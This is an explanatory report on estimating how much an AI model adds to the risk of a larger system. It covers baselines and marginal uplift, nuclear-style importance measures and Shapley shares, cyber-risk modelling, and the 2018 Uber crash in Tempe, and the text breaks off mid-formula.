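# Measuring how much an AI model adds to the risk of the larger system it works in

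## What it means to measure one model's part in a system's risk

Measuring an AI model's part in a system's risk means estimating how much more or less harm the system does because the model is in it. Hospitals, carmakers, courts and armies use trained models alongside older software, databases and staff, and any harm results from the whole arrangement. Evaluators test such models in several ways that measure different things, although people often read the results as if they measured the same thing.

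At a hypothetical port, customs officers look for vehicles that may carry contraband. An image model processes the camera feeds and flags vehicles. Other software compares the flagged vehicles with freight records and ranks them. An officer looks at the top of the list and approves each stop. Some of the drivers they stop are innocent, and each loses twenty minutes. No single figure covers everything a minister might mean by "the model's risk". The minister could want to know how often the model flags the wrong vehicle, how a smuggler might deceive the checkpoint, how many more innocent drivers lose time because the port bought the model, or whether the model was at fault on the morning officers detained the wrong person.

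### Models, components, pipelines and deployed systems

The model is the trained AI itself, without anything built around it. At the port, it is the network that turns an image into a flag. A component is any part of a larger system, so the model is one component, and the ranking software, the freight records and the officer are others. A pipeline is a sequence of components in which each acts on the output of those before it. The deployed system is the whole that operates in the world. It includes the pipeline, the cameras, the staff and the agency's rules, such as how many stops an officer must make in a shift.

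Counting the officer as a component is ordinary engineering practice. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard on system life cycles, lists humans, data and procedures as possible elements of a system alongside hardware and software.

Adcock, Wells and colleagues, in *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, call the boundary of a system "ultimately the choice of the observer" and borrow from Arthur Koestler the idea that an element can be both a whole and a part. The firm that trained the image model sells a finished product with its own interface and filters, and regards that product as the system. The contractor who writes the ranking software treats that product as a component. The contractor's own product is a component of the checkpoint, which is a component of national border control. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation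 Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, name the roles in this chain, including the producer who develops a model, the deployer who puts a system to use and the "affected entity", here the driver. They observe that a producer's internal evaluation tends to leave the others out. The firm can therefore truthfully report that its system passed every test even if nobody has tested the checkpoint.

Tests of the separate parts also may not add up to a test of the whole. Adcock and colleagues describe behaviour that can be understood only by looking at the whole system. An officer who picks out vehicles carefully when working alone may approve the top of a machine's ranked list with barely a glance. This tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs is called automation bias, and it would not show up in a test of the model or the officer alone. Engineers and lawmakers disagree about whether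 a model can be safe in itself or only a system can, but either way, whoever reports a result has to say which parts of the system it covers.

### Three methods and the question each one answers

A standalone capability test measures what a model can do, or gets wrong, when it runs apart from the system it will serve. It is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the port, this might be ten thousand images with known contents. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but success and failure on them are not equally informative. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) show this in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* with HonestCyberEval, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It gives a model direct access to the section of code where the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails even then is unlikely to manage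 a real attack, so failure can be enough to rule out elevated risk, while success is only a weak sign of danger. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to realistic, expensive ones when the early results are unclear or worrying. When a model's danger lies in its mistakes, failure is still the stronger evidence, but it indicates risk rather than safety. Failure on easy images is a reason to reject a vehicle detector, but success on them is weak evidence that it will cope with rain and a dirty lens. Even a very good detector is not enough to make a system safe. Xia and Zhu give the example of a self-parking car, which must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles, so testing its object recognition does not establish that it is safe.

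A system-level red team looks for ways to make the whole system fail or cause harm. At the port, it might smear mud on number plates, plant false freight records, or send through so many borderline vehicles at the end of a shift that the officer stops checking them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes this "macro-level" work, which it extends over seven stages of a system's life from inception to retirement, from "micro-level" red teaming of the model alone. A successful attack shows that harm is possible, but not how often anyone will attempt it. The attack may not depend on the model, either, since false freight records would also have misled officers who worked from paper. If the red team finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the team may have run out of time.

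Comparing outcomes with and without the model shows what difference the model makes. The cleanest version is a randomised controlled trial. The port draws lots to decide which days officers receive the ranked list, then counts wrongful stops on both kinds of day. Because chance assigns the days, weather, traffic and staffing even out on average. Without the draw, the result may be due to a confounder, something else that changed along with the model, such as a scanning lane that opened in the same month. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of further threats that come with AI: people in the group without the model may quietly use another one, and a supplier may update the model halfway through the study. It also offers a template for claims, with slots for the population, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect, the period and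 the alternative. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than its evidence supports. A field test observes the system in ordinary use by the people it is meant for. Its outcomes are realistic, but there is nothing to compare them with unless somebody also records what happens without the model.

Often nobody can run the trial, and analysts have to estimate the missing side of the comparison. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful one. They set values for a world without AI from historical rates and incident reports, then ask experts how each value would change if the attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark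 task. To check the process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it is little evidence that the other figures are right. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that data on harm linked directly to AI are scarce.

Sometimes evaluators can't observe even the outcome. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bail decisions, where nobody can know what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. It proposes comparing the old and new processes on things evaluators can observe, such as whether each gives the same answer when given the same input twice. This is a weak substitute for measuring harm, since a process can make the same mistake every time.

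### Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To get the expected harm, one multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Marginal uplift is a difference between two such sums:

marginal uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm under the baseline

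The baseline is the stated alternative without the model. Chen and colleagues define marginal risk in the same way, so a positive value means added risk and a negative value means reduced risk. Many buyers hope for a negative value. For example, a hospital that installs a model to catch tumours expects less harm with it than without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects to the term "uplift" because it implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be negative, null or positive. When the measured outcome is harm, a positive uplift means more harm. Organisations also use the term differently. The UK AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out with AI, while OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance from one model version to the next.

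Some invented figures for the port show how much the result depends on the baseline. With the model, officers stop 400 vehicles a day, and 40 of those stops are mistakes that delay innocent drivers by a total of 800 minutes.

| Baseline | Stops a day | Wrongful stops | Minutes lost | Marginal uplift of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old staff, working by eye | 50 | 10 | 200 | +600 minutes |
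| A larger staff, working by eye | 400 | 80 | 1,600 | −800 minutes |
| Last year's version of the model | 400 | 42 | 840 | −40 minutes |

All three answers are correct. If the port would otherwise have gone on as before, the model has quadrupled the time that innocent drivers lose. If the port was going to stop 400 vehicles a day anyway, the model has halved that time. The comparison with last year's version helps a manager decide whether to install an update, but it is no use to a driver who wants to know what automation has done to the port.

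The figures also don't measure the effect on smugglers. More stops may mean fewer weapons on the road, but there is no natural rate for converting minutes of delay into weapons. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. A new system can lower one and raise another, so anyone who wants a single total has to choose the weights and defend them.

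AI developers face the same choice of baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several candidates: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline already includes AI, each new model can look only slightly riskier than what is available while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable. If the port's supplier released six updates and each added 100 lost minutes a day, every update would look minor, but the total would be the same 600 minutes as in the first row of the table.

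*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle from European transport regulation called GAMAB, after the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but only towards safety, whereas under a rule that tolerates a small increase each time, the accepted level of risk can keep rising.

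*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage given without its baseline can make the risk a model adds look much larger or smaller than it is.

### Error rate, harm per case, total harm and blame

The model's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. Suppose the port's model flags 2,000 vehicles a day and 600 flags are mistaken, an error rate of 30%. The ranking software and the officer discard most of the mistaken flags, but 40 still lead to wrongful stops. Halving the model's error rate might halve the wrongful stops, or it might barely reduce them if the flags that disappear are ones the officer was already rejecting.

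Harm per case is the average harm each time the system handles a case. If a case is a stop, the old staff were wrong one time in five and wasted an average of four minutes of drivers' time per stop. With the model, the average is two minutes. Harm per case depends heavily on what follows a mistake. The same model with the same error rate would do far more harm per case if armed police carried out the stops instead of customs officers.

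Total harm is harm per case multiplied by the number of cases. At the port, it rose from 200 minutes to 800 because the number of stops went up eightfold, even though each stop became safer. This is a throughput effect, a change in total harm that comes from handling more cases, not from more errors per case. An evaluator who reports only errors per case will miss it. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction between a language model helping attackers mount better attacks and helping them mount more attacks. Williams and colleagues expect accident risks such as harmful health advice to grow with the number of users. This is one reason they doubt that a company can harmlessly weaken its safeguards just because a rival has weaker ones.

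A model's average effect on risk does not determine how much it is to blame for a single event. Compared with the baseline of a larger staff, the port's model reduces harm, yet it may still have set off the stop in which officers detained the wrong driver. That stop would not have happened if any one of the flag, the ranking or the approval had been missing, so asking what would have prevented it identifies all three but does not show how to divide the fault among them. Nuclear engineers have formulas, called importance measures, for how strongly a plant's total risk depends on one component, but those formulas rank components and do not assign fault. Fault depends on who had a duty to check, what they knew and how much time they had.

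The nine cases that follow range from settings such as hospitals and courts, where researchers can measure the difference a model makes by experiment, to military operations, where nobody can rerun the same events without the model. In the cases between these, evaluators have good evidence about the system's parts or about the whole system, and have to infer the rest.

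## Nuclear power plants: formulas for a component's contribution to risk

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have calculated how much each pump, valve and operator adds to the chance of a serious accident. They work from how often the parts fail and how those failures combine, because there have been too few accidents to count. The same arithmetic applies to a system that includes an AI model, provided somebody can estimate how often each part fails.

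### How engineers calculate a plant's risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they then list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens.

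An event tree follows the plant's response to one initiating event. It branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Analysts calculate a sequence's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the branches along the path. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average, and all its emergency generators also fail in one of every 1,000 such outages. With these invented figures, that sequence damages the core once in 50,000 years on average. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains that the total core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage.

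A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the faults that could cause it. Faults are combined through AND gates, where everything below has to fail, and OR gates, where one failure is enough. Analysts use the trees to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the accident. An NRC glossary gives the example of a plant whose emergency cooling pumps run on electricity. Losing outside power and all the diesel generators is a minimal cut set there. A pump fault isn't part of the set, because the pumps stop without electricity anyway. Analysts treat people the same way as machines, estimating how likely an operator is to make a mistake given the training, the procedures and the conditions at the time.

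A much smaller system shows how the numbers work. At an imaginary pharmacy, a model reads doctors' prescriptions, a database supplies each patient's allergies, and a pharmacist reviews the result before handing over the drug. A patient gets the wrong drug if the model misreads the prescription or the database is wrong, and the pharmacist misses the error. Say the model errs on 2% of prescriptions (a = 0.02), the database is wrong for 1% (c = 0.01), and the pharmacist misses one error in ten (b = 0.10). There are two minimal cut sets: the model and the pharmacist, and the database and the pharmacist. If the failures are independent of each other, the total risk R per prescription is

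R = b × (a + c − a × c) = 0.10 × (0.02 + 0.01 − 0.0002) = 0.00298

About three patients in a thousand get the wrong drug. We subtract a × c because prescriptions with both errors would otherwise count twice. Double counting can also happen when analysts calculate the risk of a whole plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* points out that a loss of outside power also interrupts the normal flow of water to the plant, so analysts who combine the trees for the two events have to count the shared risk only once.

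The figure of 0.00298 leaves out how badly the wrong drug hurts the patient. In nuclear risk analysis, a Level 1 assessment similarly stops at core damage. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates illness and economic loss. The NRC describes Level 3 as the least precise because it depends on variable conditions such as the wind.

### Four importance measures

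An importance measure compares the system's risk as it stands with the risk if one component were perfect or certain to fail. Write R⁺ for the risk if the component always fails, and R⁻ for the risk if it never does. The four standard measures are then

Birnbaum importance = R⁺ − R⁻

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R⁻) / R

Risk achievement worth = R⁺ / R

Risk reduction worth = R / R⁻

For the pharmacy's model, R⁺ is 0.10, because every prescription would then contain an error and the pharmacist would miss a tenth of the errors. R⁻ is 0.001, the risk from the database alone.

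| Component | Failure probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.66 | 33.6 | 2.98 |
| Database | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 33.6 | 1.49 |
| Pharmacist | 0.10 | 0.030 | 1.00 | 10.0 | infinite |

Which component matters most depends on the measure. Birnbaum importance is the change in risk for each unit of change in a component's failure probability, and the model ranks first on it. Lowering the model's error rate by one percentage point prevents about three times as much harm as lowering the pharmacist's miss rate by one point. But the pharmacist's miss rate is so much higher that halving it halves the risk, while halving the model's error rate cuts the risk by a third.

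*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined the two "worths" for different purposes. Risk reduction worth helps engineers choose which improvement to make. In the pharmacy, making the pharmacist perfect would eliminate the risk. Risk achievement worth helps engineers decide what to keep in good repair. The model and the database score the same on this measure, even though the model errs twice as often, because the risk would be equally high if either failed completely.

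Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth carry the same information. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) show in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely). Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the definitions are less settled than they appear from the formulas. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, describe Fussell's measure as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed, given that the system has failed. For the pharmacy's model, this probability is 0.67 instead of 0.66 because it includes the prescriptions on which the database was also wrong.

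The model's Fussell-Vesely value of 0.66 means that a perfect model would remove 66% of the risk. A perfect pharmacist would remove all of it. These values are not shares of responsibility for the risk. The three add up to 1.99 because nearly every wrong drug counts twice, once for the pharmacist who missed the error and once for the model or database that made it.

Regulators can sort a plant's parts into categories without knowing each part's share of the risk. The NRC's rule *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) lets plants match their requirements for a component to its significance for safety. Draft guidance from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, describes first categorising the components and then adjusting the requirements for each, with no more than a minimal increase in overall risk.

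The thresholds for the categories are partly conventional. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, gives an example in which a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2. A Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1 or a risk achievement worth above 100 is also enough on its own. All three parts of the pharmacy would qualify. Other applications used different thresholds, and the committee wrote that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage. It also warned that a group of components can matter a great deal even if no single member does. A panel of experts makes the final decision, and the committee wanted the panel to see the results of alternative methods too.

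### Shares that add up to one

Anyone who does want shares can use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip connected it to reliability in their report for the NRC. For the pharmacy, the calculation starts with three perfect components and no risk. It then gives the components their real failure rates one at a time and assigns each the resulting increase in risk. The increase depends on the order, so each component's share is its average increase over all six orders.

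| Order of joining | Charged to the model | Charged to the database | Charged to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, database, pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 0.00298 |
| Model, pharmacist, database | 0 | 0.00098 | 0.00200 |
| Database, model, pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 0.00298 |
| Database, pharmacist, model | 0.00198 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| Pharmacist, model, database | 0.00200 | 0.00098 | 0 |
| Pharmacist, database, model | 0.00198 | 0.00100 | 0 |
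| Average | 0.00099 | 0.00049 | 0.00149 |
| Share of total | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The general formula for component i among n components is

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any group of components other than i, s is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the risk when only the components in S have their real failure rates. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i.

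*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the total. Two components that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. A component that never changes anything gets zero. If analysts add two kinds of harm together, each component's shares also add together. These rules are reasonable for dividing a sum, but they give the pharmacist 50% whether or not anyone asked for a check.

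The shares also depend on the starting point. The pharmacy's calculation starts from perfect performance. Similarly, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from a safe baseline and divides the risk of an extreme event among the actions of AI agents. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) examines a chain of models that forecast loan losses. It starts from what borrowers actually did and substitutes one model's estimate at a time, so its shares divide up a forecasting error.

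To decide whether to install the model, a buyer needs to compare it with the alternative, which neither starting point does. Suppose the alternative is a clerk who misreads 5% of prescriptions. With the clerk, the risk would be 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005) = 0.00595. The model's marginal uplift is therefore 0.00298 − 0.00595 = −0.00297, so the model halves the risk, though it also accounts for a third of the risk that remains.

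Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also consider a narrower idea of cause, in which a component is responsible only if the system fails at the moment that component does. Their example has the same logic as the pharmacy: the system fails when component 3 and either component 1 or component 2 are broken. All three components break equally often, and each gets repaired. If breakdowns are rare, component 3 causes half of the system's failures. If the components are broken most of the time, it causes nearly all of them. The system's wiring is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from a diagram alone which component usually causes the accident.

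### What happens when the pharmacist trusts the model

After some months in which the model is nearly always right, the pharmacist starts to skim. This is automation bias, which hospital studies described later in the report measure. If the pharmacist now misses 40% of errors instead of 10%, the risk per prescription becomes 0.40 × 0.0298 = 0.01192, four times what it was. The model still reads 98% of prescriptions correctly, so a standalone capability test would give it the same score as before.

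The importance measures barely help. The Fussell-Vesely values stay at 0.66, 0.33 and 1.00, and the Shapley shares stay at 33%, 17% and 50%, because the pharmacist's miss rate multiplies every term and cancels out of the ratios. Applying the Shapley method to the increase alone, with last year's failure rates as the baseline, gives a worse answer. Only the pharmacist's rate has changed, so the method attributes 100% of the increase to the pharmacist and none to the model, even though the pharmacist would not have started skimming without the model.

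Comparing the model with the clerk does show the change. If the pharmacist would still have checked the clerk's work carefully, the model's marginal uplift goes from −0.00297 to +0.00597, so the model now doubles the risk instead of halving it. The break-even point is a pharmacist miss rate of about 20%. Whoever buys the model needs to know whether the pharmacist's miss rate will be above or below that, and they can't find out by testing the model alone.

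The model is fast, so the pharmacy might take on five times as many prescriptions. For any given risk per case, this throughput effect would multiply the total risk by five.

| Who reads the prescriptions | Errors the pharmacist misses | Prescriptions a day | Patients given the wrong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10% | 1,000 | 6 |
| Model | 10% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Model | 40% | 1,000 | 12 |
| Model | 40% | 5,000 | 60 |

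The model's accuracy is the same in the last three rows. But the rise from 6 patients to 60 overstates the model's effect if the 4,000 extra customers would otherwise have gone to other pharmacies with clerks, where about 24 of them would have got the wrong drug. The military programme Project Maven, a later case, provides real figures for a change in the number of cases.

### Estimating what AI adds to cybercrime

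The research organisation SaferAI has tried to build models of this kind for attackers who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies the method of Murray and colleagues, described in the previous section, to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on other states. The risk in each scenario is the product of the method's four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success.

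Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability of success at each stage of an attack. An attack fails if any stage fails, so they multiplied the probabilities, each conditional on success at the previous stage. Their baseline data came mostly from before attackers used AI widely. The experts estimated the values with AI using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). A computer then drew thousands of samples from the experts' ranges to combine their separate estimates into a distribution of possible totals.

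This is expensive and slow. Barrett and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to supply 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost of a scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, which answered as five invented experts.

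On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these factors together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. The absolute figures for the other eight scenarios therefore deserve little confidence. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for risk with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

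With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. It fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. Barrett and colleagues also found that the language model had replaced the long-tailed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages. Some of the apparent reduction in risk therefore comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

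They then used Shapley values to divide the change among the four factors. Since the factors multiply, they worked with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so each factor's share doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are changed. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the success rate by half, the number of attackers would account for log 2 / (log 2 + log 1.5), or 63% of the increase, and the success rate for 37%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the language model's explanation for this was limits such as the risk of arrest. This breakdown may be more useful to a defender than the total, because it suggests whether to prepare for more attacks or for more effective ones.

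SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them without further validation.

### Splitting risk between data, hardware and model

*CENTRY*, the monitoring proposal whose definition of risk appeared in the previous section, divides risk by component while a system is running. Its central formula is

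R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Each term has a budget, the maximum that the operator will accept. The monitor has access only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next exchange, measures the prediction error, and estimates which of the three sources best explains that error. If a source uses up its budget, the monitor can restrict the use of that source. To learn to recognize a data problem or a model problem from inputs and outputs alone, the monitor needs past cases in which somebody established the cause, for instance by swapping out one component at a time.

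Adding the terms sidesteps the problem that the Shapley value was meant to solve. In the pharmacy, the model poses no risk on its own, because a misread prescription does harm only if the pharmacist misses it. *CENTRY* acknowledges this and describes the sum as an operational split for diagnosis and budgeting. It does not claim that the components are causally independent or that their separate effects can be identified from behaviour alone. Which component any joint effect is assigned to depends on the method of rating and calibration.

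The formula also has no term for people, although *CENTRY* allows one to be added for human oversight. Without that term, the formula would leave out the pharmacist, who accounts for half of the Shapley total. The monitor would have to record the pharmacist's growing carelessness as a fault in the data, the hardware or the model, and the operator might then restrict a model that was working as well as ever.

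### Independence and unknown failure rates

All of these calculations need failure rates, and most of them assume that failures are independent. Neither requirement is easy to meet, even in a power plant. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip noted that failures there often happen in sequence or share a cause, such as a flood that stops several pumps at once. They wrote that assuming independence "may severely restrict" how accurately engineers can model these failures.

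The problem is worse with AI, because the cases that confuse a model often confuse people too. Suppose an auditor plants errors at random and finds that the pharmacist misses 10% of them. But the model's real misreadings come mostly from illegible handwriting, and the pharmacist misses half of those. The risk is 0.02 × 0.50 for the model's errors plus 0.0098 × 0.10 for the database's remaining ones, or 0.01098. That is nearly four times the original estimate, even though the auditor measured each component correctly.

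Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that two measures of a component's contribution to risk agree for every possible system only if failures are independent. The first is how much more often the system fails when the component has failed, and the second is how much more often it would fail if someone broke the component on purpose. At the pharmacy, harm would follow half of the model's recorded misreadings but only a tenth of the auditor's planted errors. A gap like that is a sign that the simple formulas don't apply.

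Failure rates are also harder to know for AI models. Engineers can pool the records of many similar pumps over many years, but a supplier may replace an AI model after a few months, its error rate depends on what users give it, and attackers change their behaviour once they learn what works. A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that such reactions could outweigh everything the risk models include, since attacks multiply if they are profitable and defenders spend more if they lose too much. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, because experts can take these reactions into account, and suspected that a chain of narrow questions merely hides the experts' disagreement inside a structure that the organisers chose.

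In its reply, SaferAI agreed that its models treat the factors as independent and the defences as fixed, and said it was unclear whether the gain from asking narrower questions remains once the estimates are multiplied together. It defended the approach by arguing that experts who give only a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. It hopes to check the detailed models against direct estimates. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, already combines a breakdown of the risk with a survey about the total. When respondents considered a world in which moderately skilled attackers could widely use AI to develop elite hacking tools, their median estimate of expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A range that wide can still help people decide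 which dangers to test for first.

SaferAI also cites nuclear history. The NRC's first large risk assessment, published in 1975, drew so much criticism that the agency partly disowned it four years later. But the assessment had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such an event. This suggests that listing the combinations of failures is worthwhile even if the probability estimates are poor, though one success doesn't show that the estimates were right.

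The usual remedy for poor probabilities is to replace each with a range and see which range moves the total most. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for such sensitivity analyses in its letter of 2000. For the pharmacy, the ranges might look like this:

| What varies | Range | Risk per prescription, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 1% to 5% | 0.0020 to 0.0060 |
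| Database's error rate | 0.5% to 2% | 0.0025 to 0.0040 |
| Pharmacist's miss rate | 5% to 40% | 0.0015 to 0.0119 |

If all three vary at once, the risk could be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0276, a range too wide to be useful to a patient. The exercise also wouldn't uncover a part that the analyst had left out. It does show the pharmacy's owner which missing information matters most. A week spent watching how the pharmacist checks prescriptions that the model has read would narrow the range much more than another benchmark of the model.

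## Self-driving cars: testing perception alone and testing the whole vehicle

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Prediction software estimates where each object will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software steers and brakes. A test car usually also has an operator at the wheel who can take over. Developers often test perception separately, because they can run it on recorded drives and count its errors. These counts can leave out much of the car's danger, as a death in Arizona in 2018 shows.

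### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

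| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn | None |
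| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. Even braking as gently as Uber's limits required, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But each time the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never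 labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to steer around Herzberg. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the car didn't alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alarm. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

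The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed emergency braking. This was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system on. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were Volvo's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

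The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB described her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

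A standalone test of object detection compares the software's list of objects with the true list, one moment at a time. If the test ignored labels, the software would have done well on Herzberg, since it reported something at her position from 5.6 seconds before impact. A test that counted labels would have recorded one pedestrian missed for a few seconds, which would only slightly lower a score averaged over thousands of objects. Neither test would have covered the discarded history, the delay, the disabled brakes or the phone. An importance measure could rank all of these, but only if someone had thought to include them in the fault tree.

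### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Researchers have tried to make detection scores reflect how errors affect driving. The usual score, average precision, rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises it for reporting false ones. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) pointed out that always reporting a phantom car directly ahead lowers a detector's score by about as much as always reporting one 30 metres behind. The phantom ahead could make the car stop suddenly in traffic, while the one behind would hardly matter.

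Their alternative, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's list, and measures how far the two plans differ:

PKL(A) = Σₖ D( p(xₖ | o*) ‖ p(xₖ | A(s)) )

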